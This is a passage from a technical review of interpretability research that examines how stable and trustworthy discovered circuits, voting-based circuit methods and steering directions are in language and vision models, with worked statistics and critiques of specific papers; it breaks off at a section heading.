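The researchers sorted edges by the number of conditions in which they appeared. The edges common to all five conditions were not enough to preserve performance. In Pythia-1.4B, they recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Keeping the edges that appeared in at least three conditions gives the core that preserves at least 99% of performance in every model above 70 million parameters. In this case, this simple form of voting produces a circuit that explains the behaviour about as well as the individual circuits do.

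The core also matches a known mechanism for copying. Earlier research attributed copying to two types of attention head. One records which word came before each word, and the other, called an induction head, uses that record to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that showed the standard induction pattern belonged to the core shared by all conditions. This match is better evidence than a high overlap score alone.

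The evidence about the edges outside the core is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added edges they call specific to one condition. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others, compared with 1 point for the same number of random edges. They conclude that the specific edges give a general benefit. But in every model, the gain on the circuit's own condition equals the accuracy gap between the common edges and the complete circuit. This suggests that the added set included all the circuit's edges outside the common set, not just those unique to one condition. If so, the experiment confirms that whole circuits transfer, but the contribution of the unique edges remains uncertain.

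A different test doesn't use circuits, so ACDC's choices can't have caused its result. The researchers took the activation at the last word of one prompt and inserted it into the model's run on another prompt with a different target. If the model represents the answer in the same way for both prompts, it should now produce the first prompt's target. In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time for prompts from different frequency bands, and the rate for prompts from the same band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

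### Keeping an edge or keeping its source

How strictly a researcher separates circuits from the rest of the model can affect whether two circuits seem equally good. Suppose an attention head sends its output to 40 later components, and the circuit includes only one of these edges. An edge-level evaluation gives the other 39 edges their counterfactual activations. A source-level evaluation keeps all 40 on their original activations because the head belongs to the circuit, so it tests a larger circuit than the one the researcher reports.

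For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy ranged across models from 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and from 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap between the two levels was 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B. The source-level result alone would suggest that this small set of edges was nearly sufficient. Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. Because it restores every edge from the selected heads, two circuits with different edges from the same heads become identical.

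Source-level results are still useful for claims about heads. If the claim is only that a certain group of heads is enough for the task, it is reasonable to keep all their outputs when testing it. A list of individual connections has to be tested at the edge level.

This stricter test also gives a reason to distrust very small EAP-IG circuits. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits with as many edges as the ACDC circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many edges to recover half of the model's accuracy. The ACDC circuits in Pythia-1.4B had more than 2,000 edges for copying and about 390 for verb agreement, while most of the Llama circuits in the variance study had fewer than 35. The tasks and selection rules differ, but the Llama model is similar in size to Pythia-1.4B, so it would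 be surprising if such small circuits captured everything important in it.

### Could the transfer tests have missed a difference?

A finding of no difference is weak evidence unless the test could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model should copy from the prompt. After the other, it should ignore the prompt and answer from a fixed table memorized during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling most attention heads damaged copying but preserved the memorized answers, and disabling other components did the reverse.

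The standard analysis then detected the difference in all six models.

| Comparison | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits for the same rule | 0.789 | 99.9% |
| Circuits for different rules | 0.211 | 57.7% |

Circuits of these sizes would have an overlap of 0.141 by chance. In the accuracy test, the model chooses between the two rules' answers, so 57.7% is not far above guessing. The control shows that the method can recognize two cleanly separated mechanisms, which is easier than recognizing two mechanisms that share most of their components in a pretrained model.

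The researchers estimate that their main experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an own-condition advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. This calculation treats 15 comparisons per model as independent, but they come from only three sets of data and reuse the same circuits, so the true sensitivity is probably lower.

They did detect an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model. They suspect the replacement activations caused it, because it disappeared when they set the ablated activations to zero. But zeroing also reduced the circuits in the three largest models to nearly chance accuracy, which left little room for a difference. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, though in Pythia-1.4B it was 4.8 points, larger than the 2.3 points in the original test. A small amount of real specialization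 remains possible.

On verb agreement, one of the five models, Pythia-410M, kept a significant own-condition advantage of 1.9 points after correction for multiple tests. The researchers did not repeat the activation-swapping test on that task. Their method also includes or excludes each edge for the whole prompt, so two conditions could use the same edge at different words and the difference would go undetected. The method would also miss differences in which features the conditions use inside the same component. The results therefore rule out large differences between the circuits for common and rare words in these models, but not finer ones.

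The Pythia results are also limited as a reply to the variance study. The Pythia circuits transferred across word frequencies and fresh prompts in two tasks, but nobody has shown that the Llama circuits in the settings table are similarly interchangeable. The Llama circuits' equal errors could mean that they all work equally well or that they all fail equally, and Méloux and colleagues measured each circuit on the same dataset they had used to find it. Evaluating the Llama circuits on held-out prompts, with an empty circuit for comparison, would test this directly.

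### More data may not leave one circuit

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they don't help when several answers fit every possible input equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. In the equation

$$y = (a + b)x$$

unlimited data on $x$ and $y$ can determine the sum $a+b$ but never $a$ and $b$ separately. If the sum is 3, then $a=1$ and $b=2$ fit exactly as well as $a=2$ and $b=1$. A neural network with two routes to the same answer poses the same problem, since a circuit with either route, or with both, can reproduce the output.

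In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The researchers ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that made no errors. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations of which logical operations its neurons could be carrying out.

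The interpretations can describe different algorithms. For example, a network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1:

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b)$$

It can also check for each of the two acceptable cases separately:

$$(a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

Both formulas give the right answer for all four inputs, so the outputs cannot decide between them.

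The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Language models learn a great many tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate to them from either trend. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

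These counts overstate the number of meaningfully different mechanisms. Two circuits count separately if they differ by a single connection, even one that doesn't affect the output. Circuits are also judged valid by their outputs alone. Stricter criteria, such as requiring evidence that the excluded parts are irrelevant, could eliminate many candidates. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation in these experiments, and it isn't obvious that a circuit should be rejected because it has one more neuron than another.

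Resampling can easily miss other circuits that fit equally well. Given a fixed model and unlimited prompts, EAP-IG would converge on one ranking of the edges and return the same circuit every time, unless some edges were exactly tied at the cut-off. That circuit would look perfectly stable however many alternatives there were. In the variance study, every bootstrap resample for verb agreement in GPT-2 small produced the same single edge, giving an overlap of 1.00. But on the same task, the version of EAP-IG that blends activations chose 21 different edges, with an error of 0.05 against 0.06 for the single edge.

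Whether researchers need a unique circuit depends on what they want to do with it. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Researchers who only want to predict a model's answers can likewise accept any circuit that predicts them reliably. Reliable prediction isn't enough if they want to change a behaviour by disabling a component, because the model may have another way to produce the same behaviour.

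### Backup heads

Language models do contain such alternatives. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues on the Hydra effect, in which other attention heads contribute more after a researcher disables an important one. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example.

Backup heads make circuits harder to discover and evaluate. Suppose head A normally adds 3 units to the score of the correct answer and head B adds nothing. If A's output is missing, B adds 2.5 units.

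| Heads working normally | Contribution to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 |
| A only | 3.0 |
| B only | 2.5 |
| Neither | 0 |

Disabling head A alone lowers the score by only 0.5, and disabling head B alone changes nothing. A method that tests one head at a time could therefore omit both, although disabling both together lowers the score by 3.

The usual faithfulness test has the opposite weakness. A circuit that contains B but not A runs with A ablated, which makes B take over. It scores 2.5 out of 3, a faithfulness of 0.83, even though B contributes nothing when the model runs normally. The circuit correctly describes something the model can do, but not what it does on an ordinary prompt. For the same reason, two circuits can transfer equally well without describing the intact model equally accurately. Recording each head's contribution during a normal run would distinguish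 A from B.

Redundancy could also explain why extractions disagree. Bayat Makou and colleagues separate it from noise in the extraction and from the existence of several small circuits that all pass the test. Their repeated extractions directly support the noise explanation, and the transfer results support the existence of several passing circuits. They say the evidence is consistent with independent routes in the model but does not establish them.

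Another of their results is evidence against completely separate routes for copying. When they ablated only a circuit's edges, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six. If there were a fully independent route outside the circuit, the model should have kept working. The alternatives more likely branch off and rejoin around parts that all the routes use, which would fit the shared core. Researchers could test this by disabling the edges unique to one circuit, then only those unique to another, and finally both sets together. If the model still copies correctly without either set but fails without both, the two sets are backups for each other. If it copies correctly in all three cases, neither set was necessary.

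## Can voting over many runs give a more trustworthy circuit?

If runs disagree about which edges belong to a circuit, a researcher can count how often each edge appears and keep the frequent ones. *Induction Meets Biology* uses this approach on the components of two protein language models, keeping those that appear in at least four of five circuits, each from a different random seed. In the first model, 83% of the attention heads that appeared in any circuit met this threshold, but only 36% of the neurons did. In the second, only 18% of the neurons did. The researchers suspect that many neurons matter only for particular examples.

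The conclusions we can draw from a vote over many runs depend on what differs between the runs. Two of the three methods below vary the prompts, and the third varies the settings for pruning the circuit.

### Dropping edges with an inconsistent sign

An edge's attribution score is positive if the edge helps the model prefer the correct answer and negative if it works against it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored edges on ten samples of the training data and found that some edges changed sign between samples. This happened to 9.1% of edges on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and 6.5% on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5 0.5B.

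Their filter removes such edges before building the circuit. It runs EAP-IG on $B = 10$ bootstrap resamples and calculates the mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ of each edge's ten scores. An edge stays if the whole of the following interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the side of the edge's sign:

$$m \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{B}}$$

This interval is too narrow for its purpose. The standard deviation across resamples is the bootstrap standard error, so the usual 95% interval would be $m \pm 1.96\,s$. Dividing $s$ by $\sqrt{B}$ gives the much smaller uncertainty about the average over infinitely many resamples of the same prompts. For an edge with $m = 0.02$ and $s = 0.02$, the usual interval runs from −0.019 to 0.059 and includes zero. The filter's interval runs from 0.008 to 0.032, so the edge passes a threshold of zero.

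With that threshold and normal errors, more than half of the edges with no average effect would pass, compared with 5% under the usual interval. Adding resamples would shrink the interval further, so even more of these edges would pass. The number of resamples therefore affects how strict the filter is, when it should only affect how precisely the researcher estimates the spread.

The filter was an entry in a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) explains the two metrics, which both use the faithfulness of circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, where higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, where lower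 is better. If a circuit prefers the correct answer three times as strongly as the full model does, it scores well on CPR and badly on CMD.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the filter by itself on validation data.

| Model | Task | CPR, no filter | CPR, filter | CMD, no filter | CMD, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Indirect object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
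| Gemma-2 | Indirect object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2 | Multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2 | Easy science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

CPR improved in all six cases, by 1% to 16%, but CMD got worse in four. The likely cause is too many negative edges, since the circuits for CMD rank edges by absolute score. When the researchers also required a minimum share of positive edges, CMD was better than with the filter alone in five cases and the same in the sixth. The filter helps find edges that consistently push towards the right answer, but it often makes the circuit worse if the aim is to reproduce everything the model does, including the parts that work against that answer.

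The gains were less consistent on test data. For CPR, the team combined the filter with integer linear programming, which chooses all the edges jointly instead of one at a time. The combination beat the baseline in four of six cases on the public test set. The largest gain was from 2.27 to 2.51, for Qwen on indirect object identification.

The team's full combination had a higher CPR than plain EAP-IG in seven of nine cases on the private test set, based on the baseline scores that Arad and colleagues list. But *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a different entry to the same competition, reports higher private-set scores for that baseline on indirect object identification, at 1.89 for GPT-2 small and 1.73 for Qwen. The full combination scored 1.89 and 1.71, which is no improvement on those figures.

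Mondorf and colleagues combined scoring methods instead of data samples. Averaging each edge's scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG gave a mean CPR of 1.59 over three cases, the same as the better EAP-IG version alone. The mean rose to 1.83 when they added edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep through training. Edge pruning alone reached 1.75, so most of the improvement came from adding a better method.

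### A guarantee against edits to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) aim for a worst-case guarantee that the decision about each component will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces a few examples, however maliciously. Their procedure works with any discovery method.

1. Delete each example independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Run the base procedure on the examples that remain.
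3. Repeat both steps 1,000 times and count how often each component enters the circuit.
4. Keep a component if its selection frequency is above a threshold $t$, exclude it if the frequency is below $1 - t$, and abstain otherwise.

The final circuit contains only the components that pass the upper threshold. The fourth step refers to a component's frequency over all possible random deletions, which 1,000 runs can only estimate. Anani and colleagues therefore use a statistical test that corrects for the number of components. For a network with 3,840 components and $t = 0.95$, a component must appear in about 98% of the runs to pass.

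A decision's certified radius is the number of edits it can withstand. Anani and colleagues take the formula for it from *RS-Del*. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed that formula for malware detectors that classify copies of a program with random bytes deleted, then take a vote over the results.

Suppose a component has selection frequency $p$, and someone replaces $r$ of the examples. A subsample that contains none of those $r$ examples is the same before and after the change, and this happens with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. In the worst case, the change turns every vote for the component into a vote against it on all the other subsamples. The new frequency is therefore at least

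$$p - \left(1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\right)$$

The component keeps its majority if this is at least one half. Since $p$ is above $t$, it is enough that $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} \ge 1.5 - t$. Taking logarithms and rounding down gives the radius:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - t)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

For $t = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the ratio is −0.598 divided by −0.511, or 1.17, so the radius is 1. For $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, the ratio is −0.598 divided by −0.01005, or 59.5, so the radius is 59. Huang and colleagues prove that the bound also covers insertions and deletions.

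| Deletion probability | Radius at $t = 0.95$ | Average number left from 100 prompts | Empty subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50 | almost none |
| 0.6 | 1 | 40 | almost none |
| 0.95 | 11 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 59 | 1 | 37% |

Deleting about half of the examples, much as stability selection does, doesn't certify a component against even one edit at this threshold. Large radii require very small subsamples, and most discovery methods work less well on those.

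### Smaller circuits, and sometimes better ones

Anani and colleagues' main experiment used ResNet-101, an image classifier, with 50 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The components were 3,840 channels, each responding to some visual pattern. The baseline kept a fixed share of the channels with the highest relevance scores. The table gives the best accuracy over all circuit sizes. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that standard classifiers misclassify, and ImageNet-O contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

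| Test images | Full model | Baseline circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

On ImageNet, the certified circuits contained 34% of the channels, compared with 70% for the baseline. For the class "digital watch", the channels that passed the vote responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists.

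Surprisingly, the circuits recognize their own classes much better than the whole network does, but the scoring method probably explains much of the difference. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a digital watch circuit that labeled every image "digital watch" would score 1.00. The ImageNet-O result supports this explanation, because a circuit that assigns its class to objects outside the label list is not recognizing them. Some of the gain from certification may therefore come from a stronger bias towards the right class. Testing each circuit on images of other classes would show how much.

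The gain also depends on the base procedure. Certification raised accuracy on ImageNet from 0.80 to 0.82 when channels were ranked by average activation, and from 0.81 to 0.82 with a third scoring rule. On a vision transformer, the best accuracies with and without certification differed by at most about two points.

For GPT-2 small, the base procedure was EAP-IG with 100 prompts per task. Every circuit in the next table answered all the held-out prompts correctly, so only the sizes differ. The harder version of indirect object identification uses longer prompts.

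| Task | Edges kept, EAP-IG | Edges kept, certified | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 30% | 12.9% | 58% |
| Indirect object, harder | 20% | 12.5% | 38% |
| Greater-than | 4% | 1.0% | 75% |

For greater-than, certification leaves about 325 edges instead of 1,300. These reductions are probably somewhat inflated, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $t$ and $p_{\text{del}}$ for each task and reported the best one.

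Averaging over many runs might improve circuits whatever the voting threshold. To test this, the researchers took the same 1,000 subsamples and kept every channel that appeared in more than half of them. This majority vote beat the baseline on all five image collections, but the certified circuits were clearly better than both. The strict threshold therefore adds something beyond averaging, at least for images. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on GPT-2. The proof itself can't improve accuracy, since keeping channels with a frequency above 95% without calculating a radius would give nearly the same circuit.

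They also repeated the whole procedure with 40 random seeds and found an average Jaccard index of 0.973 between the resulting circuits. They present this as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured. But all 40 repetitions used the same images and changed only the random deletions. With 1,000 deletions in each repetition, almost any vote would come out nearly the same each time.

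### What the certificate covers

A radius of 59 is surprisingly large for a dataset of 100 prompts, since it allows someone to replace more than half of them. The radius can be this large because the subsamples are so small. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, the setting for the harder indirect object task and for greater-than, 37% of subsamples are empty, 37% contain one prompt and 26% contain more. The vote is then close to a tally of circuits for single prompts, and replacing one prompt affects few of the votes.

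Whether an edge passes the vote can depend on $p_{\text{del}}$, even though the edge's role in the model stays the same. Suppose an edge is necessary for only half of the prompts, as can happen when GPT-2 small handles two orders of names differently. Suppose also that EAP-IG picks the edge whenever the subsample includes at least one of those prompts. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, the edge appears in 62% of non-empty subsamples, far below the thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95 that Anani and colleagues used. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.95$, a typical subsample has five prompts, and the edge appears in 93%, enough to pass at 0.85 or 0.9. If researchers first grouped the prompts by mechanism, as Rai and colleagues propose, and held a separate vote in each group, the edge could pass in the group where it is necessary.

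The empty subsamples are a further problem, because EAP-IG has nothing to average when there are no prompts. Huang and colleagues' theorem treats the empty sequence as a valid input, so the base procedure has to return some circuit for it. Anani and colleagues don't state what theirs returns, and each of the obvious choices causes difficulties with 100 prompts and a deletion probability of 0.99:

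- If an empty subsample counts as a vote against every edge, no edge can have a frequency above 63%, and the certified circuit is empty. The published circuits aren't empty, so the researchers must have done something else.
- If it returns a fixed default circuit, only edges in that default can pass.
- If the researcher draws again until at least one prompt remains, the vote is sensible, but the theorem no longer applies as stated.

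The derivation can be repeated for the third choice. With $N$ prompts, the probability that a non-empty subsample avoids all $r$ replaced prompts is

$$\frac{p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} - p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}}{1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,N}}$$

This must be at least 0.55 when $t = 0.95$. For 100 prompts and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, the condition holds for up to 33 replacements, instead of 59. The problem disappears with more data. With 1,000 examples, fewer than one subsample in 20,000 is empty, and the average subsample contains ten examples. In the image experiments, circuits with a radius of 59 did badly with 50 images per class, but with 1,000 they beat the baseline on every collection.

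The certified circuit can also change after the edits, because the proof shows only that a component keeps its majority, not that its frequency stays above $t$. With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, replacing one image could lower a channel's frequency from 97% to 57%. The channel would still have a majority, but the procedure would abstain on it if rerun on the edited dataset, giving a different circuit. A component that previously fell just short of $t$ could also enter the circuit.

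A component is guaranteed to still pass only if its worst-case frequency after the edits exceeds $t$, not just one half. At $t = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, this allows at most five edits, even for a component that appeared in every subsample. At $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, it allows none.

Within these limits, the certificate has an advantage over the bootstrap and stability selection because it doesn't require the examples to be independent draws. It holds for any replacement, even if a cat image replaces one of the digital watches. But it covers only datasets that differ from the original by a few examples. A fresh sample of 50 images is 50 edits away from the old one, which is outside a radius of 1.

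The certificate also doesn't show that the circuit is correct. A discovery method that ignored its input and always returned the same 200 edges would pass at any radius. Statistical guarantees about how well a circuit works require interventions on the model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for this that remain valid even if a researcher keeps adding interventions and stops whenever the result looks clear enough. Asiaee applied them to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small and found that some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

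### Voting over pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps the data fixed and varies the analyst's settings. It starts with an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are mostly features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates part of the model's computation with a few active features at a time. Each edge has a weight that measures the direct effect of one node on another.

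Such a graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it with two thresholds. A node threshold of 0.8 keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, and an edge threshold does the same for edges. CIRCUS prunes one graph with several pairs of thresholds and calculates each edge's selection frequency across them. Edges that survive every setting form the core. Other edges that survive at least half are "contingent", and Parekh calls the rest noise.

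The vote is trivial if the settings are nested. Suppose three settings keep the top 10, 20 and 30 edges of the same ranking. Only the top 10 edges survive all three, so the core is the result of the strictest setting and the other two add nothing. Parekh tested nested settings with node and edge thresholds of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99). On all 50 prompts for the language model Gemma-2-2B, the core was identical to the circuit from a single setting.

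The remedy is to pair lower node thresholds with higher edge thresholds, and vice versa. The setting (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes but fewer of their edges. With nine settings of this kind, the average Jaccard index between two pruned graphs was 0.33 for Gemma, and the core matched one of the nine graphs on only 8 of 50 prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B, the core didn't match any of the nine graphs on any of the 20 prompts.

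Crossing the node and edge thresholds may not remove the problem completely. If the two thresholds act independently, an edge survives both (0.6, 0.99) and (0.9, 0.95) exactly when it survives (0.6, 0.95), the strictest combination of the two. The vote then gives a new result only if removing nodes changes which edges pass the edge threshold. Parekh compared the core with the settings in the vote. Comparing it with the strictest combination, whether or not that was in the vote, would show how much the voting contributes.

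The core is about 40 times smaller than the combined set of edges that survive at least one setting. With nine crossed settings, it retains on average 81% of the total edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama. However, retained weight doesn't separate good selections from bad ones very well. On Gemma, the same number of edges drawn at random from the combined set retained more weight than the core on 13 of 50 prompts, and on 30 of 50 when the vote used five settings.

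### Does a stable edge matter more?

Parekh's best evidence comes from activation patching on 20 prompts. The table shows how far patching in activations from a prompt with a different answer moved the output towards that answer.

| Patched nodes | Average movement |
|---|---|
| Core | 19.4 |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| Same number of nodes with similar influence | 1.6 |
| All nodes from any setting | 34.2 |

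The core's nodes clearly matter more than random ones and account for 57% of the largest movement. Strangely, nodes with influence similar to the core's did worse than random nodes. If influence were a good guide to a node's causal effect, those nodes should have come close to the core.

The patching test probably used the core from the nested settings. Parekh's summary of the three-setting version lists a gap of 17.8 between the core and the nodes with similar influence, which is exactly the difference between 19.4 and 1.6. If so, the test supports the strictest setting as a way to find important nodes but provides no evidence for the vote.

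The same summary reports a correlation of only 0.29 between an edge's stability and the approximate effect of ablating it, so stability accounts for about 8% (0.29 squared) of the variation in the ranking by effect. Three settings allow only three different frequencies, which limits how high the correlation could be. Still, 0.29 is too low to assume that a surviving edge is important without testing it.

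A high survival frequency partly reflects the attribution scores used for pruning. In a larger vote with 25 settings, edges that survived all of them had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one. If the attribution method overestimates an edge's influence on this prompt, the edge will survive most of the settings.

For each prompt, Parekh also compared the core with the best single setting, chosen after seeing the results. The single setting did better on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts. Parekh argues that an analyst can't know in advance which setting will be best. This is a fair defence of voting as a cautious default, but the core usually isn't the best circuit available.

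Parekh states that the error guarantee of stability selection doesn't apply here, because the pruning settings are a fixed list rather than random subsamples. A frequency of 100% means only that an edge survives pruning at every setting on that list.

### Reporting every defensible analysis

Trying many settings and recording how the result changes is older than CIRCUS. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis after research on false positives showed that undisclosed choices about data and methods can make almost any effect look significant. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. For example, three pruning thresholds, two kinds of counterfactual and two evaluation metrics would give 12 analyses. A related method, the specification curve, sorts the results by size and marks which options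 produced each one.

Mahale found that the evaluation metric mattered most for circuits. CIRCUS holds the metric, the prompt and the attribution method fixed. An edge can survive every pruning setting and still disappear when the researcher changes the counterfactual input.

CIRCUS also condenses the results into one frequency per edge, which depends on how many settings of each kind the analyst includes. If an edge survives two of four settings, its frequency is 50%. Adding four slight variations of the two settings that keep it raises the frequency to 75% if they keep it too, although the analyst has learned almost nothing new about the edge. With random subsamples, more runs bring the frequency closer to a fixed value, but a list of settings has no such value unless the analyst can justify a weight for each one. A multiverse analysis avoids this problem by showing the results separately,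 but it doesn't produce a single circuit.

### Choosing what to vary

The methods support different claims because they vary different parts of the analysis.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign filter (Nikankin and colleagues) | Prompts, through the bootstrap | Model, attribution method, counterfactuals | Nothing, since the interval is too narrow |
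| Certified Circuits (Anani and colleagues) | Examples, through random deletion | Model, discovery method and its settings | Each kept component retains a majority after up to $r$ edits |
| CIRCUS (Parekh) | Node and edge pruning thresholds | Model, prompt, attribution graph | Nothing beyond the chosen settings |
| Multiverse analysis | Every choice the researcher lists | Choices not on the list | Nothing, but readers can see the full range of results |

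None of the three voting methods tests whether a circuit depends on the wording of the templates. A researcher could test this by drawing whole templates at random and running the same set of pruning settings on each draw. It would be best to report how often each edge appears under each setting separately. If an edge appears in 95% of the template draws under one setting and in 10% under another, the pooled frequency is about 53%. Pooling would make the edge look dependent on the prompts, when it depends mostly on the pruning setting.

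## How stable are steering directions, and does a stable direction steer reliably?

A circuit can change abruptly when two edges swap places in a ranking. A steering direction changes more smoothly because it is an average with no cut-off, so enough examples from one source will usually give a stable estimate. But for many new inputs, adding even a stable direction to a model's activations does not push the behaviour the right way.

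The usual recipe starts with $n$ pairs of prompts that contrast in the behaviour of interest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used questions such as whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. Llama 2 7B Chat read each question twice, once followed by the letter of the short-sighted answer and once by the letter of the patient one. If $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the layer 13 activations at those two letters, the steering direction is their mean difference:

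$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

To steer, the researcher adds $v$, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at the same layer while the model answers new questions.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean difference is the best single vector in one specific sense. Let $d$ be the difference for a random pair, $\mu$ its mean over all possible pairs, and $V$ its total variance, summed over every coordinate. The average squared distance that remains after shifting by $v$ is

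$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d - v\rVert^2 = V + \lVert \mu - v\rVert^2$$

This is smallest when $v = \mu$. In their multiple-choice tests, the mean difference also steered better than principal-component vectors and vectors from trained classifiers on all seven behaviours.

### How fast the direction settles

The average of $n$ independent pairs equals $\mu$ plus an error, and the expected squared length of that error is $V/n$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an error that spreads over many of them is almost perpendicular to $\mu$. By Pythagoras, the average then has a squared length of about $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + V/n$. Dividing the length of $\mu$ by the length of the average gives the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction:

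$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s/n}}, \qquad s = \frac{V}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Two directions from separate sets of $n$ pairs each have their own error, so their cosine similarity is lower, at about $1/(1 + s/n)$.

The number of pairs needed to estimate a direction is proportional to $s$. With $n = s$ pairs, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.71. Reaching 0.95 takes about $9s$ pairs, and reaching 0.99 takes about $49s$. If most of the variance lies in a few dimensions, the cosine will vary more from sample to sample than expected from the formula.

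Braun measured how steering directions converge as the number of pairs grows, using 36 datasets that were each about one behaviour or attitude. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference direction from 500 pairs, drew 25 random subsets of each smaller size, and compared their directions with the reference. On most datasets, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

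The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which inflates the agreement. A subset of 100 supplies a fifth of the reference, so the two averages share some of their error. For a subset of $m$ pairs out of $N$, the expected cosine is

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + s/N}{1 + s/m}}$$

When $m = N$ this equals 1, however noisy the data are. Setting the cosine to 0.9 with $m = 100$ and $N = 500$ gives an $s$ of about 31. The table lists the results expected from other comparisons at that value of $s$, and the results expected if the pairs had no direction in common.

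| Comparison | $s = 31$ | No common direction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs and the 500 they came from | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 pairs and a bootstrap resample of them | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 100 pairs and the true direction | 0.87 | undefined |
| 100 pairs and 500 different pairs | 0.85 | 0 |
| 100 pairs and 100 different pairs | 0.76 | 0 |

Most of Braun's datasets exceeded 0.9, so 31 is an upper limit for them, and the result at 150 pairs lowers that limit to about 24. These directions are fairly stable, but for a dataset near those limits, repeating the analysis with 100 new questions should give a direction whose cosine with Braun's 100-pair direction is about 0.8. The bootstrap row also calls for caution, because pure noise would give a cosine of 0.71 between a resample and the original.

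### Splitting the data in half

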